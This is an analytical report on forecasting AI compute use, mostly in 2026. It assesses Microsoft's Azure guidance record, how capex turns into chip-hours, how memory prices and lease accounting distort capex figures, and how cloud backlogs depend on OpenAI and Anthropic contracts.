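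Weaker demand, rather than late delivery, could explain the low capex. Bloomberg and CNBC reported in November that Microsoft was reviewing its relationships with specialist AI clouds, and CNBC said Microsoft had not decided which of them to drop. But Azure's growth rose to 48% in the quarter with the low capex, which is evidence against weaker demand. Outsiders can also check Hood's statement that some of the delayed contracts had moved into the first half of 2027 and that capex would accelerate then. If the contracts disappear and capex does not pick up, weaker demand will have been the right explanation.

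CoreWeave had a similar experience in 2025. That November it cut its revenue forecast for the year from $5.15–5.35 billion to $5.05–5.15 billion. Golding (2025), in *What if the data centres are real*, attributed the cut to a lack of supply, since data centres were not being built fast enough for CoreWeave to install chips and rent them out. He thought the whole industry was heading into a "procrastination spiral". At the midpoint, CoreWeave lowered its revenue forecast by only 3% but its capex forecast by 40%, from $21.5 billion to $13 billion. Most of a year's revenue comes from machines that are already running, so a delay late in the year mainly reduces the following year's revenue.

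It is simple to estimate what a delay does to compute. Microsoft has said that it will roughly double its capacity in two years, which is growth of about 41% a year. If everything arrives three months late, capacity on any given date is lower by

1 − 2^(−3/24) = 8%

With a six-month delay, it is 16% lower. These errors are small compared with the difference between 18% and 40% annual growth in Jassy's trillion-dollar forecast, provided that the delays do not keep getting longer. A constant delay postpones the growth in compute without slowing it.

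### How Azure's guidance has done

Microsoft forecasts Azure's growth every quarter, while Amazon and Alphabet give no quarterly guidance for their cloud units. The table compares Microsoft's forecasts with Azure's actual growth, both excluding exchange-rate effects.

| Quarter ending | Guidance | Actual growth | Points above midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | 33% | 34% | +1 |
| December 2024 | 31–32% | 31% | −0.5 |
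| March 2025 | 31–32% | 35% | +3.5 |
| June 2025 | 34–35% | 39% | +4.5 |
| September 2025 | 37% | 39% | +2 |
| December 2025 | 37% | 38% | +1 |
| March 2026 | 37–38% | 39% | +1.5 |
| June 2026 | 39–40% | 43% | +3.5 |
| September 2026 | 45% | 48% | +3 |

The guidance was accurate in dollars, with every result within about 3% of the revenue it implied. But it looked only three months ahead, and a simple benchmark was accurate too. Over the eight quarters from December 2024, the guidance missed actual growth by an average of 2.4 percentage points, while repeating the previous quarter's growth rate would have missed by 2.8 points. The skill of the guidance over that period is therefore only about 0.1, well below the 0.4 for the September 2026 quarter alone.

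Microsoft was worse at predicting whether growth would speed up or slow down. The midpoint of its guidance was below the previous quarter's growth in five of those eight quarters, but growth slowed in only two of the five. Its April forecast of a "modest acceleration" in the second half of 2026 from the first half was also too low. Growth was 39% and then 43% in the first half and rose to 48% in the next quarter, and Microsoft's guidance for the last quarter of the year is 49% to 50%.

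Analysts' forecasts were even less accurate than Microsoft's. Before the July 2026 call, they expected Azure to grow by 41.4% in the next quarter, according to 金融界. Azure had just grown by 43%, so repeating that figure would have been more accurate. Microsoft then guided to 45%, and the analysts moved most of the way. Wheatley (2026), in *Microsoft's stock rises on solid earnings and revenue beat*, reported that their estimate by October was $32.32 billion. That amounts to growth of about 44%. The actual figure was $33.17 billion. Once a company has given guidance, the consensus largely follows it, so a forecaster who treats both as evidence counts the same information twice.

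### Is the guidance deliberately low?

Azure's growth was above the midpoint of Microsoft's guidance in eight of nine quarters and never fell below the range. If results were equally likely to land above or below the midpoint, at least eight of nine would land above it about 2% of the time. The true probability is higher because consecutive quarters are not independent, but chance is still a poor explanation.

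Microsoft may pick numbers it expects to beat. Investors like to see a company beat its guidance, and Hood knows better than anybody which contracts start and which buildings open in the next three months. Results do seem to stay at or above the bottom of her range.

Hood gave analysts a more innocent explanation in October 2026, saying that engineers had got more work out of existing GPUs and found unused CPU capacity. She said such gains are hard to predict within a quarter. A careful finance chief would include only the gains she was sure of in her forecast, so results would usually be better than forecast.

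Her account would be more convincing if the surprises had become smaller. A forecaster who aims for the middle but keeps coming in low should learn to forecast higher, yet the misses in the two latest quarters, 3.5 and 3 points, were among the largest. Faster growth may explain some of this, since people tend to underestimate quantities that are accelerating. On balance, the guidance looks habitually cautious, whatever the motive, and users can correct for that. Adding two points to each forecast would have cut the average miss over the eight quarters from 2.4 points to 1.3 and raised the skill to about 0.5. These results overstate how well the correction works, because the two-point adjustment was derived from the same quarters. The quarter ending in December 2026 is a fair test, and the corrected forecast for it is about 51.5%.

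The same suspicion is less plausible for capex. Investors treat additional spending as a cost, and 李 reported that Microsoft's shares rose by as much as 10% after it declined to raise its plan in July. Investors don't credit a company with beating its forecast when it starts with a low capex figure and then raises it three times. More likely, the first figure covers what the company has already decided to buy, and the revisions cover later decisions.

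Azure revenue above guidance also doesn't necessarily mean more compute than expected. In the September 2026 quarter, some of the extra revenue came from customers paying more per token, the small unit of text by which providers charge for AI models, and some came from better use of machines that Microsoft already owned. Revenue beat guidance that quarter while capital spending fell short of it, so the error in one forecast is not a good guide to the error in the other.

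### Forecasts for 2027 and later

It is too early to check most of the long-range forecasts made during this boom. They can still be turned into tests with set dates, so that nobody can reinterpret them later.

Jassy has given the most precise one. In October 2026 Amazon published his projection that AWS's revenue would grow by more than 40% in 2027 and by more than 40% again in 2028. Two such years multiply revenue by at least

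1.40 × 1.40 = 1.96

If AWS also grows by 39% in the last quarter of 2026, its revenue for the year will be about $175 billion. To meet the forecast, it would then need revenue of at least $245 billion in 2027 and $343 billion in 2028. Amazon will report its results for those years in early 2028 and early 2029.

How much skill Jassy's forecast shows depends heavily on the benchmark. AWS grew by 39.3% in the latest quarter, and two more years at that rate would multiply its revenue by 1.94. If that happens, the forecast and the trend will be about 1% apart, and Jassy will have shown almost no skill. He is in effect claiming that growth will not slow as the business gets bigger. The last time AWS grew this fast, at the end of 2021, its growth fell to 12% within eighteen months. A benchmark in which growth slows to 29% in 2027 and 19% in 2028 puts revenue at only about $269 billion in the second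 year. Against that benchmark, a result of $343 billion would be an impressive success for Jassy.

The 2028 forecast is also the better test of Jassy's ability to predict demand. He says AWS has already sold most of its 2027 capacity, so his forecast for that year depends mostly on signed contracts and construction. AWS has sold only part of its 2028 capacity, and the rest depends on customers who have not yet committed. Even if both forecasts prove right, they would be weak evidence for his prediction that yearly sales will exceed $1 trillion within five to ten years. From $343 billion in 2028, sales would still have to grow 43% a year to reach $1 trillion by 2031, or 14% a year to reach it by 2036.

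Google's best-known figure was never meant for investors. Elias (2025), in *Google must double AI serving capacity every 6 months to meet demand*, reported for CNBC on an internal meeting in November 2025. Amin Vahdat, who runs Google's AI infrastructure, told employees that the company had to double its serving capacity, the compute that answers users' requests, every six months. He spoke of a thousandfold increase in four to five years. The target implies these multiples of the November 2025 level:

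| Date | Multiple |
|---|---|
| November 2026 | 4 |
| November 2027 | 16 |
| November 2029 | 256 |
| November 2030 | 1,024 |

So a thousandfold increase takes five years at this pace. After four, Google would have only a quarter of it.

The first of these dates has passed, but outsiders can't tell whether Google met the target because it doesn't publish a regular figure for serving capacity. They can't infer it from spending either. Alphabet's capex will slightly more than double in 2026, while the target calls for four times the capacity. Vahdat wanted most of the gain to come from better chips and software, because he said Google had to deliver it at essentially the same cost and, increasingly, the same power. Google can also move machines from training models to serving them. It could therefore hit the target while its electricity use grew far more slowly, so a grid planner who treated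 "doubling every six months" as a forecast of power demand could badly overestimate that demand.

A target also differs from a forecast. Vahdat told his staff what Google needed, and he may have set the number high to push them. Google could miss it because users wanted less AI than he thought, or because hardware came late and left demand unmet, so a miss would not necessarily mean that he had overestimated demand.

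In October 2025, Microsoft promised to double its capacity by the autumn of 2027. This promise is the closest to what planners need, because it concerns physical capacity instead of revenue. In July 2026, Microsoft reported that it was on track and had opened 88 data centres in the previous twelve months. But it hasn't published its starting capacity, so outsiders will have to rely on Microsoft's own account of the result unless they can measure the capacity themselves.

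### What investment plans predict in general

Economists have tested investment plans over much longer periods than this boom. Owen Lamont's *Investment Plans and Stock Returns* (2000) used a US government survey that asked firms each year, from the late 1940s to the early 1990s, how much they intended to spend on buildings and equipment. He found that these plans explained more than three-quarters of the variation in the yearly growth of inflation-adjusted business investment. The period included several recessions, so the plans were informative about falls in investment as well as rises.

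This is good evidence that companies broadly do what they say they will do, but it applies only partly to hyperscalers. Lamont's survey covered many firms in different industries, so one firm's late factory was offset by another's early one. With four companies that buy from the same chip makers and compete for the same power connections, the errors add up instead of cancelling. Lamont also studied spending, which can match a firm's plan exactly even if the factory turns out not to be needed.

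*Expectations and Investment* (Gennaioli, Ma and Shleifer, 2016) used a survey of American chief financial officers and found that their expectations of profit growth explained both planned and actual investment well. But the errors in those expectations were predictable from past profits, and the officers tended to expect too much after good years. If hyperscalers' finance chiefs think the same way, their capex guidance will be a reliable forecast of what they buy but a much less reliable forecast of how much of it customers will use, especially after a run of excellent results.

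The hyperscalers' own record is too short to settle whether they do. The capex table has ten rows, but the rows are far from independent. When errors are correlated, a group of companies carries as much information as a smaller number of independent ones:

effective number = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)

Here n is the number of companies and r is the average correlation between their errors. If r is 0.8, which is plausible given 2025 errors of 22%, 22% and 16%, four companies provide about as much evidence as 1.2 independent ones. Three years of forecasts from all four then amount to fewer than four independent observations, and the third year isn't over.

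All three years were also part of the same boom, and no hyperscaler has yet had to predict a fall in its own AI spending. The closest example is from July 2025, when Hood forecast that Microsoft's capex growth would slow. She withdrew that forecast three months later.

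## How much compute does a planned dollar buy?

A capex plan states how much a company intends to spend, and in this boom companies have usually spent at least that much. To estimate compute use from that figure, a forecaster has to know how much of it goes to AI servers, what the servers cost, how soon they start running and how heavily they are used. These factors vary so much that $10 billion could lead to several times as much compute use at one company as at another.

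### From capex to chip-hours

A chip-hour is one AI chip working for one hour. A company's spending leads to chip-hours like this:

chip-hours used = (capex × share spent on AI servers ÷ price per chip) × hours in service × share of those hours spent working

Microsoft publishes a rough guide to how much of its capex buys AI servers. About two thirds of its capex in the June 2026 quarter went on short-lived assets, mainly CPUs and GPUs. 陆 (2026) reported in *微软最新财报出炉* that the share was about three quarters in the September quarter. Some of that money buys ordinary processors and storage, but Microsoft does not say how much. The example below assumes that AI servers take four fifths of the three quarters, or 60% of capex.

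Big buyers keep the prices they pay secret, but an outside cost model gives an idea of them. *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026–2030* (Matsuoka, 2026) estimates the cost of owning and running a GB300, a recent chip from Nvidia, the largest GPU maker. The estimate is $0.174 per petabyte of data the chip moves through its memory. At the assumed speed of 15.8 petabytes an hour, this comes to $2.76 an hour. Electricity accounts for $0.15 of this and operations for $0.25. The remaining $2.36 covers the hardware over four years, or 35,040 hours, so the hardware costs about $83,000. Roughly $55,000 of that is the chip, and the rest is its share of the system around it.

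The example follows $10 billion through the first twelve months after the company pays for the machines. It assumes the machines take three months to install and then run 60% of the time. Both figures are guesses, because no hyperscaler publishes either.

| Step | Assumption | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Capex | | $10 billion |
| AI servers | 60% of capex | $6 billion |
| Chips | $83,000 each, with system | 72,000 |
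| Chip-hours available | In service 9 months of 12 | 475 million |
| Chip-hours used | Working 60% of the time | 285 million |

The company spends about $138,000 of capex for each chip it installs. Amazon's figures allow a rough check. Jassy said in October that Amazon was installing an AI chip about every 14 seconds, D'Innocenzio reported, or about 568,000 a quarter. Amazon's capex for the September quarter was $75.9 billion, according to 鲍 in *现金流“烧穿了”！亚马逊电话会*, or about $134,000 per chip. The close match is partly luck, since some of Amazon's capex goes to other things, including buildings that will open later, and many of its chips are its own Trainium, not Nvidia's.

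Modest changes to the assumptions change the result a lot. If half of capex goes on AI servers, at a price of $100,000 per chip, and the chips are in service for six months and working 40% of that time, $10 billion produces 88 million chip-hours. If the share is 70%, the price is $70,000, and the chips are in service for ten months and working 80% of the time, it produces 584 million, nearly seven times as many. The four assumptions are unlikely to all be wrong in the same direction, so the realistic range is narrower. But a forecaster who knows a company's capex exactly could still be wrong about its compute use by a factor of two.

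The number of chips bought per dollar of total spending should also change when a company refills an old site. Jassy told analysts in July that servers and networking gear pay for themselves in under three years, while a data centre can earn money for more than thirty, Millward reported. He expects each building to house five or six generations of servers. In the example, a quarter of the money goes on buildings and other long-lived assets. A company that already has a suitable building could spend that quarter on servers too and get a third more chips for its $10 billion, if the site's power and cooling can handle them.

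### Waiting chips and idle chips

Installation delays affect a chip's use in the first year far more than in the rest of its life. If installation takes six months instead of three, the company in the example gets a third less use from its chips in the first twelve months, though the chips can still do the same work later.

Microsoft has been shortening the wait between a GPU's arrival at the data centre and its first day in service, which it calls dock-to-live time. In April 2026, Nadella said this had fallen by nearly 20% since the start of the year (Shimmin, 2026, *Microsoft Q3 FY 2026 Earnings Show Cloud Growth, With Capacity Still Tight*). By July, Microsoft was reporting a fall of nearly 50% over its fiscal year in its largest regions.

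As a hypothetical example, if 10,000 chips arrive each week and each waits eight weeks to enter service, 80,000 chips are always waiting. Cutting the wait to four weeks brings 40,000 of them into service early, with no extra capex. This gain happens only once, and capacity then grows by 10,000 chips a week, as before. A forecaster who extended the jump into the next year would overestimate capacity.

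Utilisation, the share of a chip's potential output that it delivers, is harder to determine because people use the word for different things. A cloud company may count the hours customers have rented the chip, while an engineer may count the hours it is working or compare its actual speed with its theoretical maximum. Matsuoka assumes that a GB300 generating text moves data at 55% of its top speed. If it also works only 60% of the time, it delivers about a third of its theoretical output. Multiplying the number of chips by their advertised speed would then overestimate compute use about threefold.

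Matsuoka also cites a study that measured the cost of running an AI model on identical Nvidia H100s, an older chip. The cost ranged from $0.21 to $15.25 per million tokens of output, depending on how many requests the chips received and how fully they were used. A lightly used chip costs almost as much to own as a busy one, so two companies with the same capex and chips can produce very different amounts of AI output.

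### When dearer parts raise capex

AI servers need a lot of memory, which has become much more expensive. TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets* cites figures from the research firm Counterpoint showing that worldwide revenue from DRAM, the main type of working memory, was 369% higher in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, while shipments rose by about 4%. The average price must therefore have been about 4.5 times as high (4.69 ÷ 1.04), although a shift towards more advanced memory may account for part of the increase.

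This is why Amazon's extra $20 billion for 2026 tells a forecaster so little about compute. If $220 billion now buys what Amazon expected to buy for $200 billion, each dollar buys 9% less. Anyone who treated the whole increase as new machines would overestimate Amazon's purchases by 10%. The correction is to divide growth in spending by growth in prices:

growth in compute bought = growth in capex ÷ growth in price per unit of compute

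Amazon's planned spending for 2026 is 1.72 times its 2025 spending. Dividing by 1.10 to adjust for higher component prices gives 1.56, the same growth factor as in the February plan. Even 1.56 may overstate the growth in compute, because Amazon bought memory in 2025 at much lower prices than it could expect under the February plan. Matsuoka puts the rise in contract prices for ordinary DRAM at about 90% in the first quarter of 2026 alone. Better chips may have offset some of the difference.

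Server prices have been rising too. In August, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly warns biggest customers of 15% price hikes on AI servers* put the coming increase at 15%, at which a fixed budget would buy 13% fewer servers. Ferreira (2026), in *AI server makers hike prices up to 45%*, reported larger increases for some buyers, months after they had signed contracts. At 45%, a fixed budget buys 31% fewer servers.

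Evertiq's *AI keeps memory prices climbing in Q4 as consumer demand weakens* (2026) reports a forecast by the research firm TrendForce that contract prices will rise another 10–15% for ordinary DRAM and 15–20% for flash storage in the last quarter of 2026. Matsuoka estimates that memory makes up 40–50% of the cost of an AI chip's parts. If the price of that memory also rose by 12.5%, the middle of the DRAM range, the parts would cost about 5.6% more. The price of the finished chip could rise by less, because Nvidia charges far more than the parts cost and could absorb some of the increase.

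TechInsights' *Hyperscaler Earnings Takeaways Q1 2026* (2026) attributed the higher spending plans in spring 2026 to supply constraints, especially in memory, as well as to demand. Budget increases that only cover higher prices don't buy more machines, but they do suggest that demand is strong. A company whose costs rise by 10% could stay within its budget by ordering fewer machines. Amazon raised its budget instead. Ferreira found that financial firms also kept paying the higher prices because they considered the compute valuable.

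### How an accounting change removed $15 billion

In July 2026 Microsoft raised its estimate of how long its data centres and offices would last from 15 years to 25. This led to a change in lease accounting that cut its 2026 capex figure from $190 billion to about $175 billion.

American accounting rules treat a lease much like a purchase if it meets any of several tests, such as covering most of the asset's remaining life, which companies commonly take to mean at least 75%. Microsoft includes these leases, called finance leases, in its capex. It leaves out operating leases, for which it records rent over the lease term.

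Suppose Microsoft leases a new data centre for 15 years. It adds the value of the lease to capex if the building has a 15-year life, because the lease covers that whole life. If the building has a 25-year life, the lease covers only 60% of it, and Microsoft adds nothing to capex. The building holds the same chips and uses the same electricity in both cases.

A forecaster who applied Microsoft's old ratio of compute to capex to the new figure of $175 billion would underestimate its compute by 8%. The rule change also raises the share of capex that goes on chips. Two thirds of $190 billion is about $127 billion, which is 72% of $175 billion. The rise in the short-lived share of Microsoft's capex, from two thirds to three quarters between the June and September quarters, is therefore poor evidence of a move towards chips. Better evidence is that short-lived spending rose from about $27 billion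 to $34 billion, although higher memory prices account for some of that increase.

Leases also make it risky to add up different companies' capex. When a developer builds a data centre and Microsoft takes it on a finance lease, both companies record the building as capex, and the total counts it twice. With an operating lease, only the developer records it as capex, so a forecaster who adds up only the hyperscalers' capex misses the building.

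### More compute from the same capex

Leasing can give a company a lot of compute without any capex. Matsuoka reports that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, has leased its entire Colossus 1 data centre to Anthropic for about $1.25 billion a month. The data centre has more than 200,000 AI chips and draws about 300 megawatts. The lease increased Anthropic's compute but not the world's total, since the chips were already installed. World compute use rises only if Anthropic keeps the chips busier than xAI did.

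Better chips do add to the world's compute. Microsoft said in July that Maia 200, its own AI chip, delivers 30% more performance per dollar than the newest other hardware in the company's fleet. Matsuoka expects computing to become cheaper by about 25% a year if memory prices return to normal from 2028, but by only 10% a year if the shortage lasts. After three years, a dollar would buy roughly twice as much computing in the first case and about a third more in the second. The amount of compute implied by a 2029 capex forecast therefore depends heavily on memory prices.

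Software has produced the most striking gains. Microsoft said in July that the same hardware could handle four times as much Copilot work as at the start of the year. It gave the capacity its engineers freed in the September quarter to Foundry, where customers build and run AI applications, according to 格隆汇's *Azure业务猛增48%，微软发布“炸裂”业绩* (2026). Microsoft CFO Amy Hood expects rising efficiency to raise revenue per dollar of capital spending, as 钛媒体's *微软CFO：预计2027财年下半年资本支出将加速增长* reported.

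Only some of these gains raise compute use. When engineers put customers on idle machines, chip-hours go up. If they instead rewrite software so that a chip answers four requests in the time it used to take for one, customers get more answers from the same number of chip-hours. Both changes raise Azure's revenue, so outsiders can't tell from its growth how much each contributed.

A large efficiency gain in one product can be small for the whole company. If Copilot used 10% of Microsoft's chips, a fourfold gain would cut that to 2.5%, freeing 7.5% of the company's chips. It would not help a team training a new model on other machines.

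### When cheaper AI raises compute use

If AI needs less compute for each task, people might use less compute overall, or they might find so many new tasks that they use more. Economists call the second outcome a rebound. William Stanley Jevons described it in 1865, when he argued that more efficient steam engines had increased Britain's use of coal. The arithmetic is simple:

growth in compute use = growth in work demanded ÷ growth in work done per unit of compute

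Compute use rises whenever demand grows by a larger factor than efficiency. Suppose software lets each chip do four times as much work. Compute use then falls by 25% if customers want three times as much work, and rises by 50% if they want six times as much.

Spending is one way to check which is happening. If a chip-hour costs the same as before and the provider passes on the whole saving, the price of each task falls by 75%. Revenue then changes by the same percentage as compute, falling 25% if customers run three times as many tasks and rising 50% if they run six times as many. If the provider keeps the saving as profit, customers have little reason to ask for more, so compute use may fall even though cheaper AI would have attracted plenty of new work.

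Current estimates of the savings range widely. Microsoft reported in July that its own new models had cut GPU costs by 89% for one use in its Dynamics 365 business software and by up to 84% for one in PowerPoint. For GPU spending on these features to stay level, use would have to grow about ninefold in Dynamics 365 and sixfold in PowerPoint. Microsoft presumably picked its best results. For the industry as a whole, Matsuoka assumes that the memory traffic needed for each token improves by 30% a year.

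Amazon's Bedrock is probably a case of rebound. 鲍 reported that it processed nearly 17 times as many tokens as a year earlier, and that the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, spent nearly seven times as much on it. Bedrock's compute use would have stayed flat only if each token needed about a seventeenth as much compute as before, a far larger improvement than the yearly gain Matsuoka assumes. But Bedrock may have taken some of this work from other providers, in which case the world's compute use grew by less than Bedrock's.

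Nadella said in October that customers were also paying more attention to cost and making better use of models and tokens, Millward reported. Some 90% of Copilot queries went through an automatic mode that looks for the best combination of quality, speed and cost. Still, customers' use of paid credits for AI agents on GitHub more than doubled.

Whether lower prices cause a rebound in use may depend on the task. An office worker needs a limited number of slides, even if pictures for them cost almost nothing. But a programmer can set agents to work all night on problems that were never worth a person's time. A rebound becomes more likely if agents make up a larger share of AI use.

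A shortage delays these effects. For the provider with 100 units of capacity and demand for 130, a 20% efficiency gain would cut demand to 108 units if customers wanted no extra work. The provider would still use all its machines, but the queue would be shorter. A 50% gain would cut demand to 87 units and leave 13 units of capacity idle. An executive could therefore truthfully report a shortage for years while efficiency gains were steadily reducing it, and the first visible sign of those gains might be idle machines.

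Matsuoka applies this reasoning to the industry's building plans. He calculates that if efficiency improves by 30% a year, global token use must roughly double every year for four years for new data centres to earn back their cost. If efficiency improves by 15% a year, token use must grow by a factor of about 1.6 each year. Faster progress in software therefore makes the planned capacity harder to fill, unless it also brings in enough new work. His result depends on assumed prices and building schedules, and he warns that forecasts made before customers began to economise are probably too high.

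### Dollars, chips, operations or gigawatts?

Growth in compute can also look very different depending on the unit used to measure it. Suppose a company replaces 100,000 GB300 chips with 100,000 of Nvidia's newer Rubin chips. By Matsuoka's figures, each new chip draws 1,800 watts instead of 1,400 and has twice the memory speed, which largely determines how fast it can generate text. The number of chips stays the same, but power rises by 29% and the company can serve roughly twice as much AI.

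| Forecasting question | Best unit | Main source of error |
|---|---|---|
| Can companies afford the build-out? | Dollars | Lease accounting |
| How many processors will suppliers sell? | Chips, by model | Differences between models |
| How capable could new AI models be? | Operations | Advertised speed instead of actual speed |
| How much electricity will a region need? | Gigawatts | Announced sites that open late or run below full power |

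Dollars are a poor unit for comparing compute across years, because component prices can rise by 10% within months and an accounting decision can remove billions from the total. They suit investors, who need to know whether revenue will cover the cost.

To estimate how large an AI training run could be, a forecaster needs to measure compute in operations, the individual calculations that chips perform. Counting operations captures improvements in hardware, which counting chips misses. A forecaster who wants to know what AI can do with that compute has to add improvements in software separately.

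A grid planner who works in gigawatts can skip most of the steps between dollars and compute, because a power connection limits how much a site can draw whatever chips it contains. Converting capex into gigawatts is much less reliable. The 72,000 chips in the worked example would draw about 130 megawatts with cooling and other overheads, which implies $76 billion per gigawatt. Microsoft added a gigawatt in the June 2026 quarter and recorded $41 billion of capex. The two figures are not comparable, because Microsoft had paid for some of those buildings in earlier quarters, leases others outside capex and fills part of its space with ordinary servers. A planner should ask for the size and date of each connection, and use capex only to judge whether the company is likely to go ahead.

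## How much of the backlog will turn into compute use?

A cloud company's backlog is the amount customers have signed contracts to pay. Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet and Oracle now report a combined backlog of about $2.5 trillion. It seems to be the firmest evidence of future compute use that they publish, since their capex plans show only what they intend to build. OpenAI and Anthropic probably account for more than a third of the total, and both have promised to pay far more than they earn. Customers who do pay can still leave the compute idle.

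### What enters the backlog

American accounting rules let a company count contracted revenue in its backlog only for the period when the contract binds the customer. Suppose a customer agrees to spend at least $10 million a year for three years, but after the first year can cancel without penalty by giving 90 days' notice. The contract binds the customer for about fifteen months, so the cloud company adds about $12.5 million to its backlog. If the customer would have to pay a large fee to leave early, the company counts the full $30 million.

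Backlog leaves out a lot of future use. If a customer commits to $10 million of compute a year but uses $15 million, the extra $5 million becomes revenue without ever entering the backlog. Companies may also omit contracts of a year or less, and they don't count options or letters of intent.

Backlog can also be too high, because companies do not reduce it for the risk that a customer will run out of money or ask for easier terms. A dollar due in 2036 counts as much as a dollar due next month. A company has to believe at signing that the customer will probably pay, but after that the contract stays in the backlog at full value until the two sides change it or the customer's finances clearly worsen.

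Anthropic's share prospectus shows how much contract terms can differ. *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the company agreed to spend up to $120.5 billion with SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI business, under two deals that run into 2029. But either side can cancel on 90 days' notice once initial periods end in January and March 2027. If both deals ended at the first opportunity, Anthropic would owe at most about $22 billion from December 2026, at the full rate of $3.1 billion a month. That is less than a fifth of the $120.5 billion. Its contracts with Google, Amazon and Microsoft are much stricter, and set minimums that Anthropic owes "regardless of actual usage".

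Public totals mix both kinds of contract. AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026) adds up signed contracts for AI computing at face value, including optional purchases. Only $441.7 billion, or 28%, is marked non-cancellable, and all of it is Anthropic's. Public documents don't show whether OpenAI can cancel $688 billion of its contracts. But if a supplier includes one of these contracts in its backlog, accounting rules suggest that its accountants believe OpenAI can't simply cancel it.

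### Microsoft's $678 billion

Microsoft's backlog reached $678 billion at the end of June 2026, up 84% in a year. Without OpenAI it grew by 25%. Microsoft did not say how much OpenAI owed, but these figures set a minimum. The backlog a year earlier was $368 billion, so:

OpenAI's part in 2026 = 678 − 1.25 × (368 − OpenAI's part in 2025)

If OpenAI had owed nothing in 2025, it would account for $218 billion, or 32%, of the 2026 total. Its true share is higher because it was already a large customer in 2025. In January 2026, Hood put OpenAI's share at about 45% of a $625 billion backlog.

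About $203 billion, or 30% of the backlog, is due within twelve months. This part had grown by 37%, while the part due later had grown by 112%, so most of the backlog's growth is a poor guide to compute use in the next year. Even the 37% is only a rough guide, because it includes office software and other products that need few AI chips. The $203 billion also equals only 61% of Microsoft's revenue in the year just ended. Much of the remaining revenue comes from consumers, short contracts and usage above contracted minimums.

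The backlog was $677 billion at the end of September, up 73%, according to Microsoft's *FY27 Q1*. Bookings, the value of contracts signed during the quarter, were 12% lower than a year before. 格隆汇 attributed the fall to a very large Azure order in the earlier quarter, and Microsoft's *Earnings Release FY26 Q1* supports this, showing that bookings rose 112% in that quarter. Together, the two changes leave bookings about 87% higher than in the same quarter of 2024.

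The flat backlog means customers signed new contracts about as fast as Microsoft fulfilled old ones. If the $203 billion turns into revenue evenly over the year, about $51 billion left the backlog during the quarter. The total fell by only $1 billion, so new contracts must have added about $50 billion.

Azure's growth rose from 43% to 48% in the same quarter, so the stalled backlog was not a sign of stalling use. The backlog could be misleading again in the next report. OpenAI's $250 billion order entered it in the last quarter of 2025, so yearly growth will be measured from $625 billion instead of $392 billion. If the backlog stays at $677 billion, its yearly growth will drop from 73% to 8%, whatever happens to compute use.

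### Four backlogs that share two customers

The next table shows each company's latest backlog and its contracts with OpenAI and Anthropic. The backlog figure for AWS comes from 鲍, Alphabet's from Rijo (2026), *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3*, and Oracle's from 杨, *甲骨文大涨！云业务收入增长121%超预期*. The contract values come from AIStockWire, and Anthropic's minimums come from Sean (2026), *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*. "Years of revenue" is the backlog divided by the latest quarter's annualized revenue, using cloud revenue for the first three companies and total revenue for Oracle.

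| | Backlog ($bn) | Years of revenue | OpenAI and Anthropic contracts ($bn) | Share of backlog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 677 | 2.6 | 295 | 44% |
| AWS | 578 | 3.1 | 248 | 43% |
| Alphabet | 568 | 4.6 | 121 | 21% |
| Oracle | 664 | 8.6 | 300 | 45% |
| Total | 2,487 | | 964 | 39% |

These shares are estimates based on each contract's value at signing, so they include compute that customers have already used and perhaps sums that suppliers leave out of their backlogs. Alphabet's share may be too low because it omits Anthropic's plan to buy $125–150 billion of extra capacity on Google's TPU chips from 2028 to 2031, some of which Google will supply itself.

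Microsoft's future sales depend on frontier model companies much more than its current sales do. These companies brought in only a little over 10% of its cloud revenue in the year to June 2026, while OpenAI alone made up at least 32% of its backlog. Millward reported that when an analyst asked Hood about concentration in October 2025, she replied that the backlog "covers customers of all sizes". This is true, but it doesn't show how much of the backlog depends on the largest customers.

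Rijo found that Alphabet's backlog includes a $16.8 billion contract with Crux AI, a joint venture in which Google owns a minority stake. Google is therefore partly its own customer, though the contract makes up only 3% of the backlog.

Oracle's backlog is the largest relative to its revenue and will take the longest to become revenue. *AI infrastructure supply and demand* (2026), a survey of company filings, reports that only 12% of Oracle's June backlog was due within a year. On Oracle's September call, finance chief Hilary Maxson said that about half of the backlog, or $332 billion, should become revenue within 36 months. If 12% of the total, or $80 billion, arrives in the first year, Oracle would need about $126 billion from the backlog in each of the next two years. It expects revenue of at least $90 billion from its whole business this fiscal year.

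To earn that much, Oracle has to build much faster. It delivered 850 megawatts of AI capacity in the quarter to August, almost three times as much as in the quarter before. It also signed more than $30 billion of new AI contracts, but it will earn no revenue from the backlog added in that quarter until the fiscal year that begins in June 2027 at the earliest. Counting the new contracts as near-term compute use would therefore be at least nine months too early.

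### Can OpenAI and Anthropic pay?

The Wall Street Journal put OpenAI's annualised revenue at about $50 billion at the end of November 2026. Anthropic's revenue in the September quarter was $17 billion, or $68 billion a year at that rate. Your AI Reference (2026) gives the size of each company's spring funding round.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Signed compute contracts | $730 billion | $672 billion |
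| Annualised revenue | $50 billion | $68 billion |
| Contracts ÷ revenue | 15 | 10 |
| Funding round, spring 2026 | $122 billion | $65 billion |

The contracts run for years, so these ratios don't mean that either company is about to default. Anthropic's near-term bills are public. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) uses a wider total that includes leases and other purchases. Of that total, $70.7 billion falls due in the twelve months after September 2026, slightly more than Anthropic's annualised revenue. Sean reports that the company held $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments, so it could pay that year's bills even if its revenue stopped growing.

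Anthropic can't pay from savings for long. Compute and infrastructure cost it about 58 cents per dollar of revenue in the September quarter. To keep that ratio while paying $70.7 billion, it needs about $122 billion of revenue over the twelve months. Revenue growth of 25% a quarter would be enough. Revenue had just grown by 47% in a quarter, so growth could slow a great deal and Anthropic could still afford its contracts for the next year.

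Anthropic's customers can mostly leave at short notice, and its own backlog was only about $10.8 billion in June, Kahn reported. If those customers cut back, Anthropic would still be bound by its compute contracts, but the cloud companies might have to ease the terms or end up with a customer that can't pay.

OpenAI depends more on investors. Stan (2026) reports in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* that OpenAI expected to burn $278 billion of cash, more than twice what it raised in the spring. Some of its suppliers' backlog therefore depends on money that investors have not yet provided.

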